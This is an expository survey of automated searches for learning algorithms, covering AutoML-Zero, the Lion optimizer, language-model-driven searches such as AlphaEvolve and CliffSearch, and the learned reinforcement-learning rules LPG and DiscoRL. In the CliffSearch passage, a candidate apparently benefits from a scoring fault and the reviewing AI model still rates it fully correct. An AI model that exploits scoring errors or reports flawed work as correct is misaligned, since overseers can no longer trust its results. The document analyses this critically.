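The first experiments measured how hard the search was. On linear regression, one in 10⁷ programs tried by random search beat a hand-written regressor, and evolution was five times as efficient. Evolution's advantage grew as good programs became rarer. On the hardest of these problems, only about one program in 10¹² was good enough. Real and Liang (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, a post on Google's research blog, put this advantage at up to tens of thousands of times.

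For a nonlinear problem, the team generated data with two-layer "teacher" networks that had random weights. Random search found no solution. With a single teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote the weights into the program as constants. With up to 100 teachers, fixed constants no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learns its weights by gradient descent.

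This program is close to textbook backpropagation. It computes the gradient for the first layer correctly. For the second layer, it should multiply the error by each hidden unit's output, but it only checks whether that output is positive, so each change has the right direction but only approximately the right size.

The team made this search much easier than the later ones. They allowed only the 14 operations that such a network and its training require, and they fixed the number of instructions in each function, with exactly three for Predict. According to the appendix, this experiment started from random programs of fixed length, not the empty programs mentioned in the paper's introduction. The search therefore had to find a workable order for suitable operations that people had already chosen.

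### From empty programs to image classifiers

The main experiment removed most of this help. Predict and Learn could each choose from 58 operations, and every program started empty and could vary in length. Each task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as cats and trucks. The team used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and the other nine to choose among the resulting programs.

An experiment ran on 10,000 CPU cores for five days, or 1.2 million core-hours. Real and colleagues state in a competition entry that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms. According to Real and Liang, the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Gradient descent appeared later in a flawed form, which further mutations soon corrected, and a series of smaller improvements followed.

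In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a two-layer network on the held-out pairs. The team tuned the best program's three constants for full-size images and compared the program with two hand-designed baselines. The baselines received as much compute for tuning as the evolved program had for discovery and tuning together. The table gives accuracy on two-class tasks, where guessing would score about 50%.

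| Dataset | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The search did not use the last three datasets, so the program's advantage was not specific to the photographs on which it evolved. But all these tasks are much easier than the usual ten-class or thousand-class versions. *Beyond Neural Architecture Search*, a newsletter article on the work, presents the 84% as a score on CIFAR-10 without mentioning that the task was easier, and wrongly calls the evolved models "nearly state-of-the-art".

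### What the best program does

The pseudocode below follows the code Real and colleagues print for the winning program, but uses readable names. It omits a sine and two rescalings, as does their own description.

```
Setup:
    (empty)
Predict(x):
    a = x + u
    b = x - u
    prediction = dot(b, W a)
    W = W_sum
Learn(label):
    error = label - prediction
    W_now = W_now + error * outer(b, a) / norm(outer(b, x))
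    W_sum = W_sum + W_now
    W = W_now
    u = random vector
```

Between Predict and Learn, the evaluation code converts the prediction into a probability. The program has four features that machine-learning researchers already knew.

Logistic regression gives each input number its own weight. Here the matrix $W$ captures multiplicative interactions by having a weight for every pair of input numbers, so a bright pixel can count for one class when another pixel is dark and for the other class when that other pixel is bright. For full-size images, $W$ has about 9.4 million weights.

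**Normalized gradients.** Multiplying the error by `outer(b, a)`, the table of every entry of $b$ times every entry of $a$, gives the correct gradient step for this model. The program then divides by the size of a similar table, so images with large pixel values don't cause larger steps. In the printed code, the divisor doesn't include the error, so a larger error still produces a larger step, although Real and colleagues describe the gradient as scaled to length one.

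The program implements weight averaging by training with its current weights but classifying new images with the sum of all the weights it has had during training. Predict ends by loading the summed weights, and Learn then replaces them with the current ones. Learn doesn't run during validation, so the summed weights stay in place. The sum classifies images exactly as the average would, because scaling $W$ by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher probability.

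**Noise.** The random vector $u$ alters the input slightly for each training example, which probably discourages overfitting.

To measure each feature's contribution, the team removed the features one at a time and retuned the constants. Validation accuracy fell by 4.11 percentage points without weight averaging, 1.46 without the multiplicative form, 1.20 without normalization and 0.16 without noise. The drop from removing weight averaging is more than twice the program's lead over the two-layer network on CIFAR-10. All four features also helped when the team added them to simpler algorithms. The two-layer network in the table was plain, so adding weight averaging to it might well have closed the gap.

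### Adapting to different conditions

Real and colleagues then changed the tasks to see whether the evolved algorithms would change in response. To save time, they started from the two-layer network that the teacher experiment had produced, and they ran each condition 30 times alongside 30 control runs.

With only 80 training examples, 8 of the 30 runs added random noise inside the network, while none did with 800 examples. The added noise resembles dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting.

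When training was cut from 100 passes over the data to ten, all 30 runs developed a learning rate that falls over time, compared with three of the control runs. One program replaced its learning rate with the arctangent of that rate after every example. The rate drops from 0.37 to about 0.12 after 100 examples and 0.014 after 8,000.

In the last variant, the programs had to distinguish all ten classes. In 24 of 30 runs, the evolved programs computed the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix, which happened in no control run. Real and colleagues don't know why this helps, and it is the only recurring result in the paper that they did not match to an established technique.

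### What the rediscoveries prove

The AutoML-Zero team treated the rediscovery of known methods as an achievement in itself. It entered the work for the Humies, annual awards for evolutionary computation that matches human work, under a criterion that covers any result as good as one "considered an achievement in its field at the time it was first discovered". The entry lists gradient descent, linear regression, multiplicative models, weight averaging, input noise and gradient normalization. The team did not claim another criterion, listed in Humies Awards' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, for problems "of indisputable difficulty". AutoML-Zero received an award. In JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Is Evolving All by Itself*, outside researcher Risto Miikkulainen of the University of Texas called the work "a giant leap into the unknown".

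The controlled experiments are the best support for this view. Learning-rate decay appeared in every run with short training and in few of the others, so it was a response to the task, not chance. The search also had no access to papers or existing code, apart from the starting network in the last set of experiments. A language model that proposes weight averaging may be repeating something from its training data, but random mutations can't do that.

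A sceptic can argue that people supplied most of what made the discoveries possible. They divided learning into Setup, Predict and Learn, gave only Learn access to the correct answer, and converted predictions into probabilities. The list of operations includes the outer product, which gives the gradient of a linear layer in one instruction, and `maximum`, which gives the ReLU. Real and colleagues acknowledge that some human bias remains. For instance, their programs process one example at a time, so the search could not discover methods that work on batches.

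People also did much of the interpretation. The winning program's raw code contained many useless instructions, which the team removed partly with software and partly by testing the effect of each deletion. The team picked out six sections that looked interesting and kept the four that mattered. Some evolved programs computed their learning rates from another quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. On larger images that value was wrong and accuracy could collapse, so someone had to find the line and replace it with a tunable constant. The unexplained learning rate in the ten-class variant may be another such coincidence.

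The sceptic's case is strongest for the teacher experiment, which used 14 hand-picked operations. It is weaker for the image experiment, where the programs started empty and most of the available operations were irrelevant to the solution. Not all the rediscovered ideas were old, either. Weight averaging dates from 1992 at the latest, but the papers the team cites for gradient normalization appeared in 2015 and 2016.

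Both sides can accept that the search found genuine ideas, each a few instructions long. Evolution could find them because partial solutions already improved the score. An idea that needs many new instructions before it helps would be much harder to reach. Real and colleagues give deep networks as an example, because the programs had no loops or function calls and the search would have to discover each layer separately. The programs also could not represent convolutions, which the best image networks of the time relied on.

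Quoc Le, one of the four researchers, told a reporter that the ultimate goal was to find concepts that researchers could not. AutoML-Zero had not met that goal by 2020, when Real and Liang wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The project also did not test whether better algorithms would speed up the search. The paper cites Schmidhuber's 1987 work on self-improving programs as having similar goals, but says that its own search dropped the self-improvement requirement.

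### Later work with the search space

Real and Liang expected more hardware and better search methods to improve the results. In *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023), Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, including Real and Le, worked on the search method and left the AutoML-Zero search space unchanged. On the same compute budget, searches with duplicate detection found good programs sooner than searches without it. The researchers retested the winners on unseen data and noted that the 2020 paper had not controlled for overfitting when it credited duplicate detection with better final results. They studied the speed of the search and did not claim to have found a new learning algorithm.

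Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, applied the approach to robot control, describing the original tasks as toy problems. They evolved programs that control a realistic simulation of a four-legged robot, one of whose legs goes limp at a random moment. Unlike programs in the 2020 search space, which lacked function calls, these could include up to six extra functions, also evolved, which run only under certain conditions.

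The best programs kept the robot walking after the failure, whereas two kinds of neural network did not reliably learn to do so. The evolved programs also used fewer parameters and operations. But they are controllers that adjust their own behaviour while the robot moves, and they cannot train another network. The result extends the search method to a harder problem but adds no evidence about better learning algorithms.

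As of 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the search from empty programs on a much larger scale, or to have found an algorithm in this search space that others adopted. Google's next well-known result from program search, the optimizer Lion, came from a search that began with a working optimizer. The small proxy tasks would also have limited a larger search, since a program that does well on images reduced to 16 numbers each may not do well on a large network.

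AutoML-Zero has had more influence as a precedent. *RecRSI* (2026), which searches for recommendation algorithms, places it at the start of a line of research leading to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write candidate programs. *AutoSOTA* (2026) searches the entire source code of a leading research system, which is almost the opposite of AutoML-Zero's approach of starting from nothing.

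These newer searches still benefit from testing candidates and building on the best. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), between 20% and 62% of the first programs failed to run, depending on the language model. Where the first program did run, the search improved on its held-out performance in 190 of 193 cases, with a median gain of about three percentage points. Using a language model gives the search far more useful knowledge than starting from an empty program, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the search discovered a familiar method or the model reproduced it from its training data.

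## Lion and the searches run by language models

AutoML-Zero had to rediscover gradient descent before it could improve on anything. The evolutionary search that produced the optimizer Lion started with a gradient and a working optimizer, both supplied by people, and could change only the optimizer. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes this search and tests Lion on models with up to 11 billion weights.

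In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Irwan Bello and three colleagues at Google searched for optimizers by assembling update formulas from ready-made parts such as the gradient and its running average. The search produced two optimizers, PowerSign and AddSign, but it could not change how the running averages worked. Chen and colleagues later tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both for a vision transformer on ImageNet. PowerSign reached 78.95% accuracy and AddSign 78.50%, compared with 80.12% for AdamW.

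### A search that starts from AdamW

Each candidate in the Lion search is a program that runs once per training step. It receives the weights, the gradient, the current learning rate and two stored arrays, and returns the change to the weights and the updated arrays. AdamW also stores two arrays, so no candidate can store more between steps than AdamW. A program can have any number of lines, each of which calls one of 45 mathematical functions.

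Evolution worked much as in AutoML-Zero, but every program in the first population of 1,000 was a copy of AdamW. This head start was important, because the best of more than two million random programs that Chen and colleagues tried was far worse than AdamW. They also ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants. It did clearly worse than the full search despite having four times as much compute, so the full search must have gained from changes to the formula as well as from better constants.

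Each proxy task took at most 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. A search used 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but it ran only about a tenth of them because it skipped duplicates.

The full procedure, five searches and a further round that started from the best program so far, took about 3,000 chip-days. That is roughly a fortieth of VeLO's meta-training, although the chips may not be comparable. The whole project probably used more, since Chen and colleagues also report statistics from 50 search runs, which would have taken about 15,000 chip-days if all were of the standard size.

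### Promotion to larger tasks

The networks that people wanted to train were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks, so a program could do well in the search and still be useless. Chen and colleagues measured this risk by testing the best programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point in each search, the score on the larger task began to fall while the score on the proxy tasks kept rising, which means that evolution had begun to overfit the proxies. This happened 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another. Runs that overfit later tended to produce better optimizers.

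Chen and colleagues therefore tested candidates in stages. They first ran promising programs on a task 10 times larger than the proxy, and only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times larger. Most candidates were eliminated before the tests that required the most compute.

### From the evolved program to Lion

The program that came out of this selection had the following core, with the variables renamed and the formulas written out:

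```
mix    = 0.101 * gradient + 0.899 * memory
memory = 1.109 * mix - 0.109 * gradient
change = mix / sqrt(mix * mix)
```

The last line computes a sign in a roundabout way. Dividing a number by the square root of its square gives 1 if the number is positive and −1 if it is negative. The evolutionary search started from AdamW, which also divides an average of gradients by a square root, so this line is only a few edits away from the original program.

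The evolved program also clipped the gradient, took its arcsine and computed a hyperbolic cosine that had no effect on the result. Chen and colleagues removed the cosine, then the clipping and the arcsine after seeing no loss of quality without them. They then simplified the first two lines. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the second line is equivalent to keeping 99% of the memory and adding 1% of the new gradient. With the unrounded constants, it keeps 99.7%. Rounding therefore shortened the memory from about 330 steps in the evolved program to about 100 in Lion.

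People made the final choice too. The search had found other good programs, some of them similar to the hand-designed optimizers AdaBelief and AdaGrad. Chen and colleagues preferred Lion (short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum") because it was simple, needed little memory and had scored well. In the notation used for AdamW, Lion is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \left( \operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda \theta_t \right)$$

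$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ by default. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly $\alpha$ at every step.

### One step of Lion and AdamW

Two weights late in a training run might both equal 0.05. Their gradients have usually been about 0.1 in size, so AdamW's average of squared gradients, $v$, is 0.01 for both. The average gradient, $m$, is 0.09 for the first weight, whose gradients have mostly had the same sign, and 0.002 for the second, whose gradients have mostly canceled. Each weight now receives a gradient of 0.1.

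For a vision transformer, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$ in AdamW, and $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 10$ in Lion. The table uses these values and assumes, for simplicity, that both optimizers have stored the same $m$.

| | Weight with steady gradients | Weight with noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9\,m + 0.1\,g$ | 0.091 | 0.0118 |
| AdamW: change from the gradient | −0.00091 | −0.000118 |
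| Lion: change from the gradient | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Weight decay, both optimizers | −0.00005 | −0.00005 |
| New weight with AdamW | 0.04904 | 0.04983 |
| New weight with Lion | 0.04985 | 0.04985 |

AdamW moves the first weight almost eight times as far as the second, while Lion moves both by the same amount. AdamW multiplies $\alpha$ by a number that is usually smaller than 1, whereas Lion always multiplies it by 1 or −1. Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate. It also needs a larger $\lambda$, because the decay strength depends on $\alpha\lambda$.

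Earlier hand-designed optimizers, such as signSGD from 2018, also used the sign of the gradient. Lion is distinctive because it uses two averaging constants with one memory. The memory changes slowly, but the newest gradient still makes up 10% of the mix whose sign decides the step, compared with only 1% if Lion used a single constant of 0.99.

Chen and colleagues tested versions of Lion with one constant instead of two. On a vision transformer, these versions reached 79.54% with the constant set to 0.9 and 79.90% with 0.99, compared with 80.12% for AdamW and 80.77% for Lion. The search thus contributed a small but useful detail, the second constant, which earlier sign-based optimizers lacked.

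### Lion's results and their limits

Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. A vision transformer that needed at least 16 chips with AdamW fitted on 8 with Lion, and Lion's steps were usually 2–15% faster than those of AdamW and Adafactor. These savings follow from Lion's update formula, so they do not depend on how carefully anyone tuned the baseline.

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed, as the following results from Chen and colleagues show:

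| Task | Baseline | Baseline's result | Lion's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet | AdamW | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same with strong data augmentation | AdamW | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AdamW | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Image–text model (BASIC-L), ImageNet without training on its labels | Adafactor | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Image generation, error score (lower is better) | AdamW | 4.7 | 4.1 |
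| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, 21 language-understanding tasks | Adafactor | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The largest claimed saving is a fivefold cut in the compute for training on a large photo collection. That figure compares models of different sizes, because a model with 305 million weights trained with Lion matched one with 633 million trained with AdamW. Lion also did well with the size held fixed, as the smaller model was more accurate after 1 million steps with Lion than after 4 million with AdamW.

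Lion helped less with language models as the amount of training text grew. On two fairly small collections of text, it needed between half and two-thirds as many steps as AdamW to reach the same loss. Chen and colleagues also trained three models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) each. They saw no difference between Lion and Adafactor in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The Lion models scored slightly higher on language tasks, but Chen and colleagues call perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

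The batch size may also have favoured Lion. On the vision transformer, AdamW worked best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096, and the ImageNet comparisons for transformers used 4,096. Chen and colleagues argue that large batches are common because they let many chips work in parallel. That is a fair reason to test them, but someone free to choose the batch size would probably see a smaller gap between the two optimizers. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both, but outside the language experiments they left AdamW's averaging constants at their usual values. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned these constants for both AdamW and Lion, a fairer test.

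In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, Ranganath (2026) still describes AdamW as the dominant choice three years after Lion appeared. Ranganath warns that reported gains over AdamW may shrink when researchers tune both optimizers fairly or test larger models. This warning is about new optimizers in general rather than Lion specifically, but it agrees with what Chen and colleagues found in their largest language experiment.

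*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) describes a much smaller search that also produced a sign-based rule. The search evolved combinations of seven ready-made terms for 13 hours on one older GPU. The winning rule adds the sign of the gradient to an Adam-like term, and it beat Adam on three small image datasets in runs of 1,000 steps. The sign was one of the seven terms, so the result only modestly supports Lion's design. The winning rule also included a learning-rate schedule, and Marfinetz does not report giving Adam one, so the schedule alone could explain part of the gain.

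### Candidates written by language models

Random edits mostly produce programs that fail or that do the same as before. A language model can rewrite a whole passage at once, and it has read a great deal of working code. Several groups have therefore kept the evolutionary loop and let a language model make the changes. The best-known system is the one in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a user sets it up and what happens then:

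1. A person writes instructions, supplies a starting program and provides an evaluator, a piece of software that runs a program and scores it.
2. The system takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator compiles, runs and scores the changed program.
5. The system adds the program to the database if it is correct and ranks near the top, and returns to the second step.

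AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger one to make deeper suggestions. To stop its database of programs from filling up with near-copies, it can keep separate populations or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Language models nevertheless tend to propose candidates similar to those they already have. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models in such a loop on eight problems, including route planning and packing. In the title, "optimizer" means the language model that improves the candidates. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. Models that proposed more unusual candidates did not do better.

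Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found that candidates usually become more alike as a search goes on, and that the quality of the early candidates predicts the final result. In some cases, the search did worse than asking the model for many independent improvements to the starting program. Starting the search from the best of a varied pool of such improvements raised the scores of three well-known systems by 2–21%.

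Neither group tested optimizers, and most of the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues are several generations old. If the same holds for learning rules, a search that starts from a good hand-designed optimizer will probably return a variation on it.

### Faster code for an old rule

AlphaEvolve's main published effect on the training of neural networks was to speed up an existing computation, not to find a new learning rule. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which software splits into smaller blocks that fit on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them for one kernel (a short, heavily used piece of code) in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google DeepMind reports that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reports that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments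 instead of weeks of expert effort.

The two percentages together show how much room is left. If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, it must previously have taken about 5% of the training time, since

$$0.05 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.01$$

Even an infinitely fast version of that kernel would have saved no more than 5%. Larger savings require improving many other parts of the code.

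The difference between faster code and a new learning rule is easiest to see in a formula. Write $N$ for the number of steps that a training run needs to reach a given loss and $s$ for the seconds that each step takes. The total time is

$$\text{time} = N \times s$$

Faster code reduces $s$ without changing $N$. Apart from rounding, the network goes through the same weights as before, only sooner. A new learning rule takes the network through different weights, and so changes $N$. It can also change $s$, as Lion does by making each step slightly faster.

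Faster code is also much easier to search for than a better optimizer. An evaluator can check within seconds or minutes whether a kernel gives the right answer and how long it takes, using the same chip and matrix sizes as the real training run, so there is no need for a proxy task. A new optimizer has to be tested in whole training runs, which is why the Lion search needed its series of larger tasks.

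The faster version of VeLO that Janson and colleagues wrote for PyTorch was the same kind of improvement as AlphaEvolve's kernel, although people wrote it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the speed-up its models achieved on a training-code task rose from about 3 to 52 times. This figure also describes faster code and does not measure whether the models could design a better optimizer.

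AlphaEvolve has changed an optimizer in at least one case. It modified a procedure that uses gradient descent to search for new ways of multiplying small matrices, including the procedure's optimizer, starting values and loss. The modified procedure found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The procedure serves only this mathematical task, and Google DeepMind does not report using it to train neural networks. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that Google has used algorithms from the system in critical parts of its infrastructure.

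### New optimizers built on Muon

*CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), developed at IBM Research, uses a language model to search for new optimizers directly. Claude Opus 4.6 performs every task in the loop. It chooses which candidates to combine, writes the combinations, repairs faulty ones and proposes new ideas. It also reviews each candidate and scores it for correctness and originality. A candidate counts as a winner only if it passes both reviews and scores above the median of its generation.

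Each run had a population of eight and lasted four generations, so it tested at most 32 candidates, about a thousandth as many as one Lion search. The starting programs were Muon, Adam and AdamW. Each candidate trained a small language model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works three times, for 10,000 steps each time. The language model running the search cost roughly $5–10 per run, and training the small models took most of the time.

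Mroueh and colleagues made four runs. They gave the model either short or detailed instructions, and asked for either code alone or code with a theoretical explanation. The table shows the best new optimizer from each run that passed the review. The Adam program they started from had a loss of 2.442.

| Instructions | Output | Best new optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Code only | MuonSophiaV3_CosGate | 1.766 |
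| Short | Code and theory | MuonCausalMomentum | 1.778 |
| Detailed | Code and theory | MuonCauchyTrust | 2.873 |
| Detailed | Code only | MuonSOAP | 3.763 |

All four are modifications of Muon. The one with the lowest loss runs Muon's orthogonalization for one extra round and adds two controls on step size. One reduces the influence of the momentum when it points in a different direction from the current gradient, and the other shrinks the step when the gradients are noisy. Other hand-designed optimizers already use similar controls. In the two runs with detailed instructions, the model compared candidates more closely with published work and rejected more of them as unoriginal, including one with a loss of 2.558. Neither run produced an approved optimizer that beat Adam.

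The wins over Adam in the other two runs are weak evidence of better optimizers. Mroueh and colleagues used fixed settings for all candidates and did not tune Adam, so a new optimizer could win merely because its steps happened to be a better size for this task. The test may also reward optimizers for overfitting less. In a related experiment with the same text and number of steps, the researchers saw signs of overfitting, with low losses on the training text and high losses on new text. Reducing overfitting is of limited use for large language models, which normally see most of their training text only once or a few times.

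In the related experiment, the system redesigned the connections between a network's layers. The best design had a validation loss of 0.0073, which means that it typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 99%. Nobody can predict unfamiliar Shakespeare that well, so a fault most likely let the network see the characters it was supposed to predict. The reviewing model still gave the design 5 out of 5 for correctness, and Mroueh and colleagues present it as a discovery. The losses in the optimizer runs are far more plausible, but a loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep a candidate that benefits from a scoring error, unless a reviewer catches the error.

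### Evolved rules for reinforcement learning

The usual algorithms for reinforcement learning rely on a few standard devices. One is a second network that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, prohibited such devices during the search to force the language model to look for something else. The model wrote complete training procedures, while the agent's network and its optimizer, Adam, stayed fixed. (The system DiscoRL represents such a rule as a neural network instead of code.)

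The searches scored each candidate rule by 25 full training runs, five on each of five simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a search of ten generations used about 1,200 GPU-hours. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus each ran two searches, and GPT-5.2 found much better rules in both.

The two best rules, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, learn a model of the task and use it to plan a few moves ahead. CG-FPD then trains the agent to imitate the plans, while DF-CWP-CP improves the agent by gradient descent through the simulated future. Sygkounas and colleagues compared them with four standard algorithms on ten tasks, five of them new. The table shows five of the ten, including Swimmer and Walker2d, which were not used during evolution. Higher scores are better.

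| Task | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −128 (PPO) | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | −62 (DQN) | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | 95 (PPO) | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The evolved rules did far better on Swimmer and far worse on Walker2d, so they are not a general improvement. The comparison also favors them. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the evolved rules' settings after the search, but they describe no such tuning for the standard algorithms in the main text. They also scored each agent by its best performance during training, which hides the fact that the evolved rules often reached a good level and then lost it.

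Sygkounas and colleagues describe both rules as new combinations of known mechanisms rather than fundamentally new forms of update. Imitating a planner and learning inside a simulated world are established ideas in reinforcement learning, so prohibiting the usual techniques led the model to other existing ones.

### Adoption in large training runs

According to Chen and colleagues, Google uses Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. That model is a large commercial system, but it is not one of the large language models that use the most compute.

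The developers of such language models who are known to have moved away from AdamW switched to Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek-V4. It reports the claim that Muon reaches the same loss as AdamW in about half as many steps. These cases show that AdamW can be replaced at this scale, but they are not evidence for machine search, because people designed Muon. The AlphaEvolve kernel was used in Gemini's training, but it only made the code for the existing learning rule faster. Companies often keep the details of their largest training runs secret, so a machine-proposed optimizer could be in use without outsiders knowing.

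## Learning rules for reinforcement learning, from LPG to DiscoRL

DiscoRL is a learning rule for reinforcement learning that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. It grew out of LPG, a 2020 system, and is the best evidence so far that a machine can find a better learning algorithm than people have designed.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action, and training should change the policy so that the total reward rises. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so most algorithms also train a value function $v(s)$, which estimates the reward still to come. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.90 to the value. The agent doesn't have to wait ten steps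 to learn this, because it can move its estimate for one state towards

$$r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1})$$

which uses its own estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

### LPG and predictions without a preset meaning

People invented value functions and bootstrapping. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave a machine neither and tried to have it discover something that does the same job. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a neural network with weights $\phi$ that trains an agent with weights $\theta$:

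1. The agent takes 20 steps. In each state it outputs its policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers, to which the designers assign no meaning.
2. LPG, an LSTM, reads the 20 steps from last to first. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, the vectors $y$ for this state and the next, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.
3. LPG outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$.
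4. The agent makes the chosen action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also moves $y$ towards $\hat y$.

In symbols, the agent's weights change in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb E\left[ \hat\pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big) \right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and $\alpha_y$ sets the importance of the predictions. LPG never receives the observation itself or the identity of the action. The same rule can therefore train agents with different inputs and any number of actions.

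At the start of meta-training, $y$ has no influence on the agent's behaviour. It becomes useful only once LPG has learned both to store useful information in $y$ and to use it when computing $\hat\pi$. This made meta-training unstable, so the team added penalties on extreme outputs and a procedure that chose the agent's learning rate and $\alpha_y$ separately for each environment. Removing any of these measures tended to make training very unstable.

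LPG learned from 960 agents at a time in 15 toy environments. Ten were small grids on which the agent collects objects. The other five were chains, in most of which the first action decides whether a reward of 1 or −1 arrives up to 50 steps later. The outer loop used A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm that trains a policy and a value function, and computed the meta-gradient by backpropagating through five agent updates at a time. On most of the 15 environments, LPG then trained agents better than A2C did, so the search had found a better algorithm for these tasks than the one it used.

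The learned predictions were essential to this result. A variant that received an ordinary value function and learned only how to change the policy did much worse than LPG and no better than A2C. Oh and colleagues found that $y$ contained much the same information as a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate. It could also recover values for other discount factors from $y$, which isn't possible from a conventional estimate because that is a single number.

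LPG transferred only partly to Atari games. Meta-trained only on the grids and chains, it surpassed human scores on 14 of 57 games. It beat A2C on a few, such as Tutankham, but did worse overall. The team chose LPG's final version and settings by their scores on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, so Atari slightly influenced the result too. Meta-training on more of the toy environments raised the number of Atari games on which LPG beat human scores, and the chains helped especially.

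### How DiscoRL works

LPG's results suggested training on more and harder environments, but this makes the meta-gradient harder to compute. As *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains, backpropagation through an agent's whole learning process soon runs out of memory. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), five of whom had also worked on LPG, built software that could compute meta-gradients for hundreds of agents in complex games. It saves memory partly by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all.

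A DiscoRL agent has five outputs:

- the policy $\pi(s)$
- a vector $y(s)$ with no preset meaning, as in LPG
- a second vector of this kind, $z(s,a)$, for each possible action
- an ordinary value estimate $q(s,a)$ for each action
- an auxiliary prediction about the policy, $p(s,a)$, for each action.

A second network, the meta-network, is the learning rule. It starts with random weights, so at first it is a random rule. Like LPG, it reads a short stretch of experience backwards, but it sets a target for the whole policy, $\hat\pi$, as well as targets $\hat y$ and $\hat z$ for the two free vectors. The agent then reduces the loss

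$$L(\theta) = \mathbb E\Big[ L_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{x \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D(\hat x, x_\theta) \Big]$$

where $x$ stands in turn for the policy and the two free vectors, $D$ measures the distance between a target and the agent's output, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$. DiscoRL also has a recurrent memory that lasts from one update to the next, so its targets can depend on how the agent's training has gone so far.

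DiscoRL replaces the loss but not the optimizer, which is still an ordinary one such as Adam.

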